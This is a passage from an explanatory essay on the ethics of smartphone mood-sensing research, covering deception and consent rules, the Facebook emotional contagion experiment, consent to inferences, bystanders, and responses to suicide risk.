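If reactivity is confined to the first week, researchers can remove it by discarding the data from those seven days. That would be half of the data in a two-week study, but about 8% in a 90-day study like MoodCapture.

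### What open methods can do

Tossell, Kortum and colleagues (2012), in *Getting Real*, set out a way to log natural phone use with participants who know exactly what the researchers are collecting. They accept that telling people may increase reactivity at first, and try to reduce it by other means:

- The study runs for as long as possible, because the effects of observation wear off, though they give no fixed time.
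- Logging happens in the background, on the phone's usual interface, and requires nothing from the participant.
- The researchers avoid meetings during data collection, since each one is a reminder.
- Software on the phone replaces names and numbers with codes, and passes on facts such as a message's word count without its content.

Protecting participants' privacy may improve the data, because people who fear that someone will read their messages may write different ones. Tossell and colleagues recommend explaining the study and its protections in detail before it begins, partly because earlier work had found that this reduces reactivity. They report that their logs were more accurate than participants' own accounts of their phone use. They did not compare their participants with people who did not know they were being logged, so some reactivity may remain.

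Mood studies cannot follow all of this advice. Momentary assessment prompts people several times a day, and Tossell and colleagues name such prompts as a cause of reactivity. Researchers can send fewer prompts, but then they have fewer self-report labels for training models.

Toth and Trifonova's method suggests another approach. A researcher could ask for consent first, then collect what the phone had already recorded over the previous two weeks, before the owner knew about the study. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire asks about the same two weeks, so completing it once on the first day could provide the label. Participants would be fully informed before sharing any data, and could not have changed their behaviour in response to the study. The data would be limited to whatever the phone had kept, which may include app use but is unlikely to include every movement. There would also be only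 one rating per person, so the study would reveal little about changes from day to day.

Anyone who wants to hide a study's purpose must therefore show that they considered the alternatives, although an open method may not always be available.

### Small risks and free choices

The US federal regulation on research with people defines risk as minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations (HHS, *UNOFFICIAL Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

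It is unclear how to apply this to a phone. Many apps already record their users' location, but treating a study that does the same as adding no risk beyond daily life would let researchers rely on practices that people may not know about or may resent. A mood study also creates a file that links a named person to their depression scores, which a map app does not.

Small risk alone does not justify withholding a study's purpose, because people may object to a harmless study. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) therefore adds the condition that researchers should not deceive participants about anything that would affect their willingness to take part.

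Withholding the purpose of a mood-sensing study is hard to justify, because the researcher has to believe that knowing it would change how people behave during the study but not whether they join. That may be true of a detail such as the exact second at which a camera takes a picture, but it is much less likely to be true of the fact that the study is estimating depression.

*Using Smartphones to Collect Behavioral Data in Psychological Science* (Harari, Lane and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 1,516 college students, 96% of whom said they would take part in research that let them track their own states and behaviour. Of those, only 46% would share data from their phone's sensors, and 54% would answer questionnaires at least once a day. People may not do what they say in a survey, but the figures suggest that their willingness to take part depends on the details of the study.

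The survey also suggests that researchers can be honest about a study's purpose and still recruit participants. The students gave improving their mental health (58%) and keeping track of stress (58%) as reasons to take part. A researcher who hides an interest in mood loses volunteers with these motives as well as the reluctant ones.

### What debriefing can repair

A 1982 principle of the American Psychological Association describes debriefing as giving participants information about the study after data collection and trying to remove any misconceptions. *Principle H*, an Athabasca University teaching page that reproduces the principle, adds a textbook definition in which one aim is to undo the harmful effects of deception.

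Debriefing can correct participants' false beliefs about a study, but by then they have lost the chance to refuse. Athabasca University's *Principle E*, on deception, treats this as the serious ethical dilemma, because people might not have taken part had they known the truth. Offering to delete their data partly restores that choice. Researchers have to make the offer before they train their final model, because deleting the records afterwards does not remove what the model has already learned from them. The offer gives little protection if nobody accepts it, as happened in MoodCapture.

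Deceiving participants is a bigger problem in longer studies. In a laboratory, a false story may last for an hour, and the psychologist can correct it before the participant leaves. In a 90-day study with three questionnaires a day, a participant could answer 270 times under a false impression. Some people will drop out and stop replying to messages, so a study run entirely online may never debrief those most annoyed by it. Partners and friends who appear in photographs will seldom be told anything.

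The content of a debriefing can also be a problem. Participants who are told that a study was estimating whether they were depressed may ask for their estimate, which may be both alarming and wrong. The 1982 principle allowed psychologists to delay or withhold information for humane reasons, provided they took special care to ensure that no harm followed.

In their 2016 guide, Harari and colleagues treat debriefing as the last step of a study that is open with participants, not as a remedy for withholding information from them. They recommend a session at the start to explain what the app collects and one at the end to discuss the study's goals and offer participants a copy of their data. They also say participants should be able to have their data deleted at any point.

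### When a US ethics board can alter consent

The federal regulation is known as the Common Rule, and it applies to research that US federal departments conduct or support. An ethics board may waive consent altogether, or approve a consent procedure that omits or changes some of the usual elements, such as the explanation of the study's purpose. Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* reproduces four conditions from the version in force before 2018:

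- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The change will not harm participants' rights and welfare.
- Researchers could not practicably do the research without the change.
- Whenever appropriate, participants will receive further relevant information afterwards.

The current version, 45 CFR 46.116(f), keeps all four conditions and adds a fifth for studies that use identifiable private information. Researchers must show that they could not practicably do the study with de-identified information. A mood study could usually match sensor data to each person's ratings with code numbers, although location records that end at the same house every night identify the phone's owner fairly well.

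Most proposals to hide a study's purpose would succeed or fail on the "practicably" condition. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia advises its researchers that the word refers to whether they could carry out the research, not whether getting consent would be difficult. The hospital also asks for a thorough justification if the data do not exist yet, because researchers could normally ask people for consent before collecting them. Phone-sensing studies nearly always collect new data. To meet the condition, a researcher would have to argue that honest consent would ruin the results, and the evidence that reactivity is weak counts against that.

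Emory University's *Waiver of Consent* suggests that boards also consider whether participants would generally object if they knew about the waiver and the reason for it. A board could find out by describing the study to a separate group of similar people and asking them.

A board that alters consent may omit or change particular elements, but not the general requirements in 46.116(a). One of these is to give people the information a reasonable person would want in order to decide whether to take part. If a reasonable person would want to know that an app is estimating their mood, a board cannot use an alteration to approve a consent form that omits this. It would have to waive consent completely, which is harder to defend when the researchers are already talking to the participants.

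### The exemption for authorised deception

Since 2018, some studies with deception have been exempt from most of the Common Rule. The exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", such as having adults play an online game or solve puzzles in a noisy room. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, with no significant lasting effects, and the researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Under the exemption, researchers may deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the study only if the participants agree in advance to be unaware of them or misled about them.

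SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, saw the exemption for benign behavioral interventions as meant for studies in which an ethics board would add little protection, because the risk is low and people have agreed beforehand (*Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention*, 2017). According to University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Benign Behavioral Interventions Guidance*, the committee reads "brief" to mean that an intervention should last from a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. Data collection may continue for longer, but if it is hard to separate from the intervention, both must be brief.

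Months of mood sensing do not fit the exemption, because a passive study has no short intervention separate from the sensing. A researcher could try to get round this by adding one, such as ten minutes of cheerful videos before eight weeks of sensing. But the exemption also covers only spoken or written answers, data that participants enter, and audiovisual recording, which excludes steps, location and screen unlocks. Photographs might count as recording, but the researcher would still have to believe that nobody would find the study embarrassing, which is difficult after the complaints from MoodCapture participants.

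A study that falls outside the exemption can still be legal, but an ethics board has to review it. The board can approve authorised deception if the study meets the conditions for altering consent.

Universities also disagree about whether incomplete disclosure needs the same advance agreement as deception. The University of Maine's guidance requires it only for deception, while William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* requires it for both. The regulation can support either reading, because it applies to research that involves "deceiving" people but requires them to accept being "unaware of or misled regarding" the purpose. Two teams could therefore face different requirements for the same study, though the stricter reading adds only one sentence to the consent form.

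### The psychologists' code

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows psychologists to use deception only if the study's significant expected value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let people withdraw their data.

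The right to withdraw data is more definite than the Common Rule's conditions, which require researchers to give participants further information only "whenever appropriate". The time limit could also leave participants in a long phone study waiting a long time for an explanation. If a team recruits people over two years and waits until the last of them has finished, someone who took part in the first month will wait almost two years. The standard permits this delay but recommends telling participants the truth when they finish.

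Standard 8.03, on recording voices and images, leaves more room for secrecy. As reproduced in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, the standard normally requires psychologists to get consent before they record. One exception covers observation in public places, which does not include a phone in someone's bedroom. Another lets psychologists who use deception ask at the debriefing for consent to use the recordings. In principle, a psychologist could photograph people first and ask afterwards, but only if the study met the conditions of 8.07, including that no workable open method exists.

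The American Psychological Association's ethics code binds the association's members, but computer scientists lead much of the research on mood sensing. The code is also being revised. *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for the association's August 2026 convention, lists a session on the current draft and the public comments, which closed in March 2025.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

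The best-known dispute over a hidden study of mood concerns a Facebook experiment that altered what people saw and analysed what they wrote, without using phone sensors. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had done their part of the work at Cornell University, published it in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. They tested whether people's emotions spread to their friends through posts alone.

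For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people who used the site in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of emotional words. The system hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each person had a fixed chance, between 10% and 90%, of not seeing any given post of the type being hidden when the feed loaded. Hidden posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages.

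Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. They needed different rates because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative ones. Hiding 10% of the positive posts removes about 4.7% of the whole feed, compared with about 2.2% for the negative posts.

The researchers then counted emotional words in these people's own status updates. Among those who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words was 0.1 percentage points lower, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words was slightly higher. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words was 0.07 percentage points lower and the share of positive words was slightly higher.

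The largest of these effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02, meaning the groups' averages differed by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one whose feed had lost positive posts would have used fewer positive words about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference was detectable only because each group contained about 155,000 people who had posted that week. Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects still matter at Facebook's scale, and estimated that even a much smaller one would correspond to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

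The experiment measured participants' words rather than their feelings. A person who reads gloomy news from friends may write in a more subdued way out of politeness, without feeling worse. Counting words from a list is also crude, since "not happy" contains a positive word. Nobody asked the participants how they felt, and asking would have revealed the study.

Nobody asked the Facebook users for their consent either. According to the paper, the work was consistent with the Data Use Policy that users accept when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". But *Forbes* reported that the policy did not mention research when the experiment took place in January 2012, and that Facebook added the word four months later, in May. Even a policy that mentioned research would not have told users that Facebook might remove their friends' cheerful posts as part of an experiment.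 Users could not opt out and received no debriefing. Most who heard about the experiment learned of it from news reports in June 2014, more than two years later, and could not find out whether they had been in it.

This was closer to a complete waiver of consent, though no ethics board had granted one. It was not deception or incomplete disclosure in the usual sense, because both involve people who know they are in a study. Cornell's board decided that it did not need to review the project because the university's researchers had worked only with results and had no access to users' data. Facebook, as a private company, was not bound by the Common Rule.

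In July 2014, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an editorial expression of concern about a Facebook study it had published. Its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that the data collection may have involved practices "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and of letting participants opt out. He added that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. The journal did not retract it.

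Kramer defended the study's aim in a public post, saying that Facebook wanted to examine a common worry that seeing friends' good news makes people feel left out. He said the team had hidden only a small share of posts. He apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused and conceded that its benefits may not have justified that anxiety.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended the experiment more broadly in *Nature*, calling it controversial but not an egregious breach of ethics or law. They argued that Facebook filters everyone's feed all the time, and that nobody knew whether its usual filter was better or worse for people's mood than the altered ones. If the public punishes companies for publishing such research, the companies may keep experimenting but stop publishing. Meyer argued elsewhere that an ethics board could properly have approved the study, because the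 risk was low and full disclosure would have spoiled the result.

The warning about secrecy is a good reason to protect publication, but it does not show that asking for consent was impossible. The comparison with ordinary filtering is a better argument about risk than about consent. People who accept that a company chooses posts to hold their attention have not agreed to let it choose posts to test whether they become sadder. The only stated condition for selection was use of the site in English, so the sample presumably included people who were already depressed. The average effect was tiny, but it does not show how those people were affected.

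Meyer is also partly right about disclosure, because someone who knows that Facebook is hiding cheerful posts this week will read the remaining ones differently. But the company could have asked for volunteers whose feeds it could alter at some point in the coming year, without telling them when or how. As a rule of thumb, a comparison needs about 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, which is 40,000 people when d is 0.02. Four groups would have needed 160,000 volunteers, or about one in 5,000 of the more than 800 million people who then used Facebook each month. Volunteers might differ from other users, and detecting the paper's smaller effects would have taken far more of them, but they would have known that they were in an experiment.

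## Consent to data and consent to inferences

Facebook's users had accepted its data policy, but few could have guessed that accepting it would let the company experiment on their mood. Mood sensing raises the same problem even when data is collected openly, because people may agree to share their data without agreeing to what others infer from it.

### What consent requires

To give informed consent, a person must receive the relevant information, understand it, choose freely, have the mental capacity to choose, and be able to change their mind later. These conditions are fairly easy to meet for a five-minute blood test, but phone studies can last much longer. A quarter of the studies reviewed by Dumas and colleagues ran for six months or more, and *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* describes a project that gathered up to 12 months of iPhone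 and Apple Watch data from over 4,000 people.

Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues (2018) write in *Data mining for health* that people need to know who collects their data and when, where it is stored, who can see it and how others could use it, including what others will infer from it and how likely those inferences are to be wrong. Some of these authors worked at Mindstrong Health, a company in the field, so they were not hostile to the technology. Researchers can usually provide all of this information except the details of the inferences, because many collect the data to find out what it reveals and how reliably.

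People can forget what they agreed to, or be unsure of its purpose, even when they could read about the study before consenting. In *Using Mobile Phone Sensor Technology for Mental Health Research*, Boonstra, Nicholas and colleagues (2018) tested an app called Socialise on 32 Australian volunteers. For four weeks it recorded their location and scanned for nearby phones. Of the 13 who completed the final survey, one "wasn't sure what the purpose was". Another had mostly forgotten that the app was recording their location, and was slightly uncomfortable about how easily they had forgotten.

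An app's design can make people more or less likely to forget that it is sensing them. In *Feasibility of smartphone-based digital phenotyping to measure visual function*, people with inherited eye diseases consented in a single session and afterwards needed to open the app only for questionnaires. The Korean app in *App-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Problematic Smartphone Use During Examination Weeks* let students look at the data it was collecting, which reminded them of the sensing.

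A free choice is harder when the person asking has power over the person answering. Martinez-Martin and colleagues worry about employers and the military, and about services that people can use only if they share data. Patients may also find it awkward to refuse their own doctor. In the Spanish study *Digital Phenotyping of Behavioral Instability*, clinicians identified suitable patients, but a separate research team explained the study and recruited them, and the patients were not paid.

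Pressure can also build up after someone has freely agreed. In *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*, Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2025) interviewed 58 people in the United Kingdom with psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality, about a system that would alert patients or their clinicians to early signs of relapse. Several participants expected to feel obliged to go out, walk more or sleep better so that their data would please the psychiatrist.

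A participant can leave a study by deleting the app, but researchers may draw inferences from the missing data. According to *Digital Assessment of Metacognition Across the Psychosis Continuum*, a drop in sensor coverage may itself be a sign of worsening symptoms and relevant to a patient's safety. Watching for such drops is medically sensible, but a patient who switches off location for a private afternoon may get a worried phone call. An app could avoid this with a pause button, which one of Eisner's participants suggested, if researchers promised not to interpret its use.

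### Why agreeing to one is not agreeing to the other

People can consent only to what they could reasonably understand at the time. Someone who lets a map app use their location understands that the app will have their location, and perhaps that it could be used to work out where they live. But few phone owners have heard of the link between location and mood, and people could not discover it from their own movements because it comes from statistical comparisons between many people. So when they agree to share their location, they are not agreeing to an estimate of their mood.

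This argument applies only to inferences that an ordinary person could not have foreseen. A person who posts a photograph of their leg in plaster can hardly object when others conclude that they have broken it. People will disagree about some cases. Many might guess that their messages reveal their mood, but few would guess that their step count does.

Boonstra and colleagues point out that predictive systems not only collect data but also create new information about a person's mental health. Someone who has not noticed that they are becoming depressed cannot have chosen to share that fact. The new information may also be false, so a person who shares accurate data can still be labelled inaccurately.

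One objection is that people accept broad purposes elsewhere, such as when they donate tissue for medical research without knowing which studies will use it. Some evidence from mood research supports this. Lee, Kang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding Privacy Risks and Perceived Benefits in Open Dataset Collection*, recorded 31 types of data from the phones and wearable devices of 100 students for four weeks. They were building a public dataset for software that detects states such as mood. Given the choice, 85 students agreed to release all their data and 15 asked to leave some out. Most did not consider the data very sensitive, and their ratings did not change over the four weeks.

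But a broad purpose still has limits that people can understand. They can see that estimating mood falls under "research on mood" but not under "weather forecasts". Lee's students had joined a project about feelings and could withhold what they liked. Their consent is less convincing for what strangers may later do with a public dataset, since nobody could have described those uses to them.

Researchers can ask for consent to inferences even though they cannot predict every later analysis, because a consent form can list kinds of conclusion instead of methods. Nobody running a photo study in 2013 could have predicted what software could infer from the background of a picture a decade later. Researchers can state that they will estimate mood and sleep but not religion or sexual orientation, and that they will ask again before adding anything to the list.

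Martinez-Martin, Greely and Cho (2021), in *Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications*, put a similar idea to a panel of specialists in computing, psychiatry, law and ethics, along with people who had experienced mental illness. In the final survey of 17 panellists, there was strong agreement (at least 80%) that consent should cover the possible inferences and their limitations, in words that an average 12-year-old could read. There was only moderate agreement that this was feasible. Two panellists warned that people already feel overwhelmed by consent information, and the researchers accept that complete informed consent may be unachievable.

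If so, consent does not justify inferences that participants do not understand. Researchers need another justification, such as an ethics board's waiver, or they should not draw those inferences.

Removing names from the data does not fully solve the problem either. The panel strongly agreed that people may share non-identifying raw data without consent, but one member objected that raw data can never be non-identifying. Location data supports that objection. *Digital phenotyping, behavioral sensing, or personal sensing* (Mohr, Shilton and Hotopf, 2020) cites a study of 1.5 million Europeans in which four location points were enough to single out 95% of them. Only six of the 42 studies reviewed by Shen and colleagues explicitly mentioned anonymising their data. An advertiser or insurer that wants to act on someone's estimated mood has to link the estimate to that person anyway.

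People infer each other's moods all the time without asking, which is perhaps the best objection to requiring consent for inferences. A friend might notice, for example, that someone has stopped coming to the pub. But people generally know what their friends can see, and can explain that they have been busy. A phone's owner can't correct an estimate they don't know about. Some of Eisner's participants made a similar distinction. They objected to a system that would send their data to clinicians automatically, but were willing to show and discuss the same data at an appointment.

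### Priva-See

Radway and colleagues tested what happens when people see inferences about themselves. They recruited 465 adults in the United States through the recruitment site Prolific and paid them $15 each. Participants installed the Priva-See app and gave it access to their photos, calendar, contacts and location, and on iPhones their reminders. Language models analysed the data and drew conclusions about each person, and the system selected five of these for being sensitive, specific and probably accurate.

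The system used little data by commercial standards, taking at most ten photos and the phone's current location but no location history. But it looked for revealing photos, for instance in folders with "private" or "secret" in their names. The models were freely available and ran on eight processors, and participants waited less than three minutes on average.

Participants rated each conclusion:

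| Rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Radway and colleagues compare this with a study in which data brokers were right about people's age group and gender 24.4% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the brokers had to answer a fixed question, whereas Priva-See could choose what to infer. Some of its conclusions, such as that the owner lives in a suburb and probably has dependants, would fit many people. But a company with years of location history and thousands of processors could presumably do better.

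Only 61 of the roughly 2,300 inferences (2.6%) concerned mental health, and the published examples concern diagnoses and treatment more than mood. In one case, the model inferred that the owner was taking medication for ADHD from the calendar entry "Happy 2 Months on Concerta". Other inferences came from therapy appointments or a screenshot of a post about trauma. Drawing inferences from what people have written down is much easier than estimating a feeling from movement. Priva-See therefore provides good evidence of how people react to inferences, but little evidence of how well phones detect mood.

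The model correctly inferred that one person belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members lived in the area. A person who shares their location to use a map would hardly expect to reveal their religion. The same reasoning would give a wrong answer for a neighbour who is not a member.

People felt somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences, but with only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate inference made them uncomfortable, the usual reason (65%) was that the subject was private. An accurate estimate of low mood might well make people uncomfortable for the same reason.

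Before and after using the app, participants rated on a five-point scale how comfortable they would be giving a social media app each permission. Comfort fell for all four kinds of data. Radway and colleagues report the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of giving a higher rating. Raising e to that change gives the factor by which the odds are multiplied. The last column applies this factor to a person who, before the study, had an even chance of rating their comfort above a given level.

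| Permission | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | −1.13 | 0.32 | 24% |
| Calendar | −0.82 | 0.44 | 31% |
| Location | −0.73 | 0.48 | 32% |
| Contacts | −0.52 | 0.60 | 37% |

These figures are for a participant who gave the inferences average ratings. Comfort fell further among those who had disliked their inferences. Radway and colleagues also conclude that accurate inferences caused a larger fall, but the evidence for this is weaker because the 95% confidence interval includes zero for photos, calendar and location.

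In an optional final question, 52% wrote that they would change how they grant permissions, 28% wrote that they would not, and 13 people wrote that they would share more. About 14% mentioned better understanding what others could infer, and 21.5% mentioned better understanding what the permissions contained, so many people had evidently not understood even what data they were sharing.

The study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing inferences. Participants also read repeated warnings about privacy and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody checked whether they later refused real permissions. Still, if people had already taken such inferences into account, seeing five examples should not have changed their answers this much.

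Radway and colleagues recommend that every phone should require apps to give a reason when they ask for access, and that the request should also describe the risks. A location prompt might warn that the app can probably work out where the owner lives and works. They also want phones to do the following:

- Check new data on the device itself and alert the owner to sensitive items, such as a photo of a medical bill.
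- Record which photos an app opened, and not just that it used the photo library.
- Let owners preview possible inferences before they grant access.
- Ask separately for permission to collect data and permission to infer sensitive traits from it.

A separate request for permission to draw inferences would build the distinction between data and inferences into the phone. But the phone could enforce only the permission to collect data, because it can't control what a company infers on its servers. The prompts also wouldn't cover the motion sensors that apps can read without asking.

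### What people say they accept

Many patients are willing to share phone data, but far from all. For *Psychiatry Outpatients' Willingness to Share Social Media Posts and Smartphone Data*, Rieger, Gaines and colleagues (2019) surveyed 238 people in a US clinic waiting room. They asked the 201 who had a working smartphone about 14 kinds of data that researchers might collect. Support ranged from 41% for the length of texts received to 61% for hours of sleep, and half would share how long they spent at home. Two-thirds of those who answered would let their therapist see the same data.

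Sleep, the most acceptable item, was an inference. The survey explained that researchers would estimate it from when the screen was on or off. This suggests that people do not object to inferences as such, at least when someone explains them and the result seems useful. The survey did not ask whether researchers could use the same screen data to estimate depression.

Willingness to share also differed between groups. On average, men would share 8.6 of the 14 kinds of data and women 6.3. White patients would share 7.4 and patients of other races 5.2. A study that enrolls only people who agree to share everything will therefore probably have a less diverse sample, which may make its model less accurate for the people left out.

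Participants in Eisner's interviews expressed a wider range of feeling than the percentages reflect. Of the 58 participants, 25 had minimal concerns about passive sensing, while seven were close to horrified. One compared it to wearing a wire. Twenty were uneasy about location sensing in particular, including some who accepted the other kinds. Some participants warned that tracking could feed paranoia.

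People's comfort with sensing depends on who receives the data. The 13 people who completed the Socialise survey were more comfortable with sensing for research or medical treatment than for advertising. Charron, White and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective acceptability of digital phenotyping among pregnant and parenting people*, interviewed 11 people in the United States who had recently given birth and been treated for opioid addiction. They broadly supported studies by researchers they knew and trusted, but objected to companies collecting data for advertising and to government tracking. One said that people often don't know what they are consenting to when they press "accept". Both groups were small, and their existing ties to research probably made them trust researchers more than most people do.

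Commercial scandals can also damage trust in research. In Rieger's survey, 30% of respondents said that news of Cambridge Analytica, a company that had misused Facebook data, made them more hesitant about letting university researchers collect their phone data.

Some Socialise participants did not know what the data was for but were happy to help an institute they respected. Boonstra and colleagues argue that researchers should not accept this trust in place of understanding, because participants may feel betrayed if the data is used in ways they did not expect.

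### The dispute over the field's name

Mohr and colleagues argue that the name "digital phenotyping" hides from participants what the practice involves. Computer scientists had been calling it context sensing, mobile sensing or personal sensing for years when the medical term appeared in 2015. A doctor can tell from the word "phenotyping" that the aim is to identify a patient's characteristics, but to most patients it only sounds medical and complicated. They would not guess that it involves recording where they go, how they sleep and whom they contact in order to detect mental illness.

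The authors prefer the term "personal sensing" because "sensing" suggests automatic collection in the background and "personal" is a warning that the information is intimate. They compare it with "bypass surgery", a term patients can more or less understand. They think plain language is particularly needed because digital health companies have not always earned trust. In one study of 30 leading apps for mental health and giving up smoking, more than 80% shared data for advertising or marketing, but only 28% disclosed this in a privacy policy.

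Their case is reasonable, but they don't test whether the name changes what participants understand. "Personal sensing" also describes the data better than the inference. A person could know that an app senses their movements without knowing that it estimates their mood. "Estimating your mood from your phone" would be clearer than either term. A good consent form can also make up for an obscure name, as MoodCapture's did.

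### Asking better and asking again

Researchers can present the information in layers, with the most important points first and details for anyone who wants them. Martinez-Martin and colleagues suggested in 2018 that apps could present information in stages. This helps with long forms, provided that the first layer states the inference. If the opening screen says "we collect movement data" and the word "depression" appears four screens later, most people will miss the inference.

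Repeated consent is a way to deal with participants forgetting what they agreed to. Fuller, Shareck and Stanley (2017), in *Ethical implications of location and accelerometer measurement in health research studies*, consider ongoing consent crucial for participants to understand how precise and extensive the data is. When Eisner's team asked how often people would want to reconfirm their consent, the most common answer was monthly, or about a dozen requests in a year-long study. Each request reminds participants that someone is observing them, which may affect their behaviour, and some participants may start to agree without reading. It would make sense to ask sooner whenever the researchers want to draw a new kind of inference.

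Several of Eisner's participants wanted to choose which kinds of data to share. One proposed separate choices for physical data and for personal data such as calls, texts and location. Some would let the system use data that their clinicians could not see. Location is an obvious candidate for a separate question. But consenting to each sensor separately does not let people control what is inferred from the data. If a person refuses location but allows steps, calls and screen use, their mood can still be estimated, though perhaps less accurately. They might also welcome an estimate of their sleep from screen data but object to an estimate of depression from the same data.

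Showing people the inferences drawn from their own data is a direct way to seek their consent to those inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 people explored what a system had inferred from their own ChatGPT history before judging whether the inferences were acceptable. The researchers collected an inference only if the participant chose to share it. *From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"* (2025) reports a survey that used sample charts and an interactive map to show what location data reveals about how someone travels.

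A preview of mood estimates is harder to provide. The software would need days or weeks of data to produce one, so a new participant could see only someone else's example. It would also have to infer the person's mood before they had agreed to it. Running the preview on the phone and deleting the result if the owner declines would solve most of this second problem. Since an estimate can be both alarming and wrong, people could also choose whether to see theirs, as long as they know it exists.

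### Bystanders

None of these remedies helps people whose data reaches someone else's phone. Socialise searched for nearby phones every few minutes and treated a phone as "known" if it appeared on at least three different days. It replaced each phone's identifying address with a code that cannot be turned back into the address, but the code stays the same. The app can therefore still recognise a colleague's phone every morning, although the colleague has not consented.

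Priva-See also made inferences about other people. About 24% of its inferences concerned "the user or someone close to them", and others were explicitly about relatives or children. It inferred a pregnancy from a calendar entry about an ultrasound scan, and the participant identified the pregnancy as their sister-in-law's. She might not have told anyone else yet. According to *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026), research on augmented reality has found that controlling an app's access to data is not enough when consent depends on social relationships.

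Researchers cannot ask every bystander on a crowded train for consent, but they can avoid keeping information about them as individuals. A study that needs to know how busy a place is can store the number of phones nearby and discard the codes that identify them. If it needs to know whether the participant is with familiar people, the phone can check this itself and upload only the result. A study that infers the mood of a participant's partner is much harder to justify, because the partner is one identifiable person whom the researchers could ask.

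### People whose capacity changes

Mood disorders can affect the ability to make decisions, although most people with depression can still consent. In a long study, however, someone may agree while well and feel differently when ill. Martinez-Martin and colleagues note that monitoring may upset people more once they have symptoms such as delusions or anxiety.

The change does not always go in that direction. One of Eisner's participants, who did not want continuous monitoring, suggested letting clinicians ask for particular data for a limited time, and expected to say yes when really unwell. Another worried that tracking exercise could help in a good period and do harm in a bad one. Both were stable enough to be interviewed, so their predictions may not match what they would want during a relapse.

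A participant could agree in advance, for example, that a named relative may be told if the participant becomes manic, or that the app should stop collecting location if the participant becomes paranoid. A request for monitoring to continue even if the participant later objects is more difficult. There may be a case for respecting that request in treatment, but research is not primarily for the participant's benefit, so a refusal there should end the monitoring whatever the person's state of mind.

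It would be especially wrong to use the mood estimate to decide that someone lacks capacity. Researchers would then be using the software's output, which is often wrong, to override the person's objection to the software. To judge capacity, they need to talk with the person or have a clinician assess them.

### When the data suggests danger

Researchers who collect data about mood may find signs that a participant is thinking of suicide. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) surveyed 24 experts and repeated part of the survey with 21 of them after a day of discussion. All agreed that participants should know before they join whether their answers can lead the team to contact them or break confidentiality, and that they must be told not to rely on the study to keep them safe.

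There was less agreement on what to do. When a participant seems to be in imminent danger, 94% thought the team should respond within 24 hours, and 72% within 12. Only half supported asking the emergency services to check on someone at high risk. Some considered this a last resort, partly because encounters with the police are more dangerous for ethnic minorities.

Studies vary just as widely in how they respond to signs of suicide risk. In a Chinese study, *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a high-risk answer sent an automatic alert to the team, which contacted the participant within 15 minutes, or the parents if there was no reply. The researchers in *SIMON*, a study of suicidal thoughts, decided not to respond in real time, arguing that there is no agreed way to measure current risk and that their app uploaded data only over Wi-Fi. They gave participants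 local helpline numbers instead. Telling participants that nobody will respond in real time may be safer than promising monitoring that fails when a phone is offline.

Intervening can also defeat the purpose of a study. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* gives the example of contacting participants every time they report hurting themselves, which might discourage them from reporting it. But the review says that contact may be appropriate when a participant scores high for suicidal intent, and that it would not spoil the results.

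All of these procedures rely on what participants report, such as a wish to die or a suicide plan. Passive data is much weaker evidence. If 10 people in a group of 1,000 were in danger, a sensor model with the depression test's 75% accuracy would flag about 255 people, and sending the police to all of them would mean nearly 250 unnecessary visits.

A better response to a sensor alarm is to ask the person how they are. If the answer is worrying, the team can follow the procedures for self-reports. Asking is possible only if participants know that the software estimates their mood, or at least will not be shocked to find out. Anyone who estimates mood covertly must either reveal the sensing or ignore a possible emergency.

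## Privacy harms and surveillance uses

Researchers who suspect from a mood estimate that a participant is in danger have a reason to help, but advertisers, employers and insurers with the same estimate have other interests. The phone's owner may never learn that these parties have it.

### Why an inferred mood is private

A model trained on other people's data can use a year of phone unlock times to estimate when the owner slept badly and perhaps felt low. Few people would mind a stranger knowing one of those times. The private information comes from combining them, so a rule that protects only sensitive inputs would leave it unprotected.

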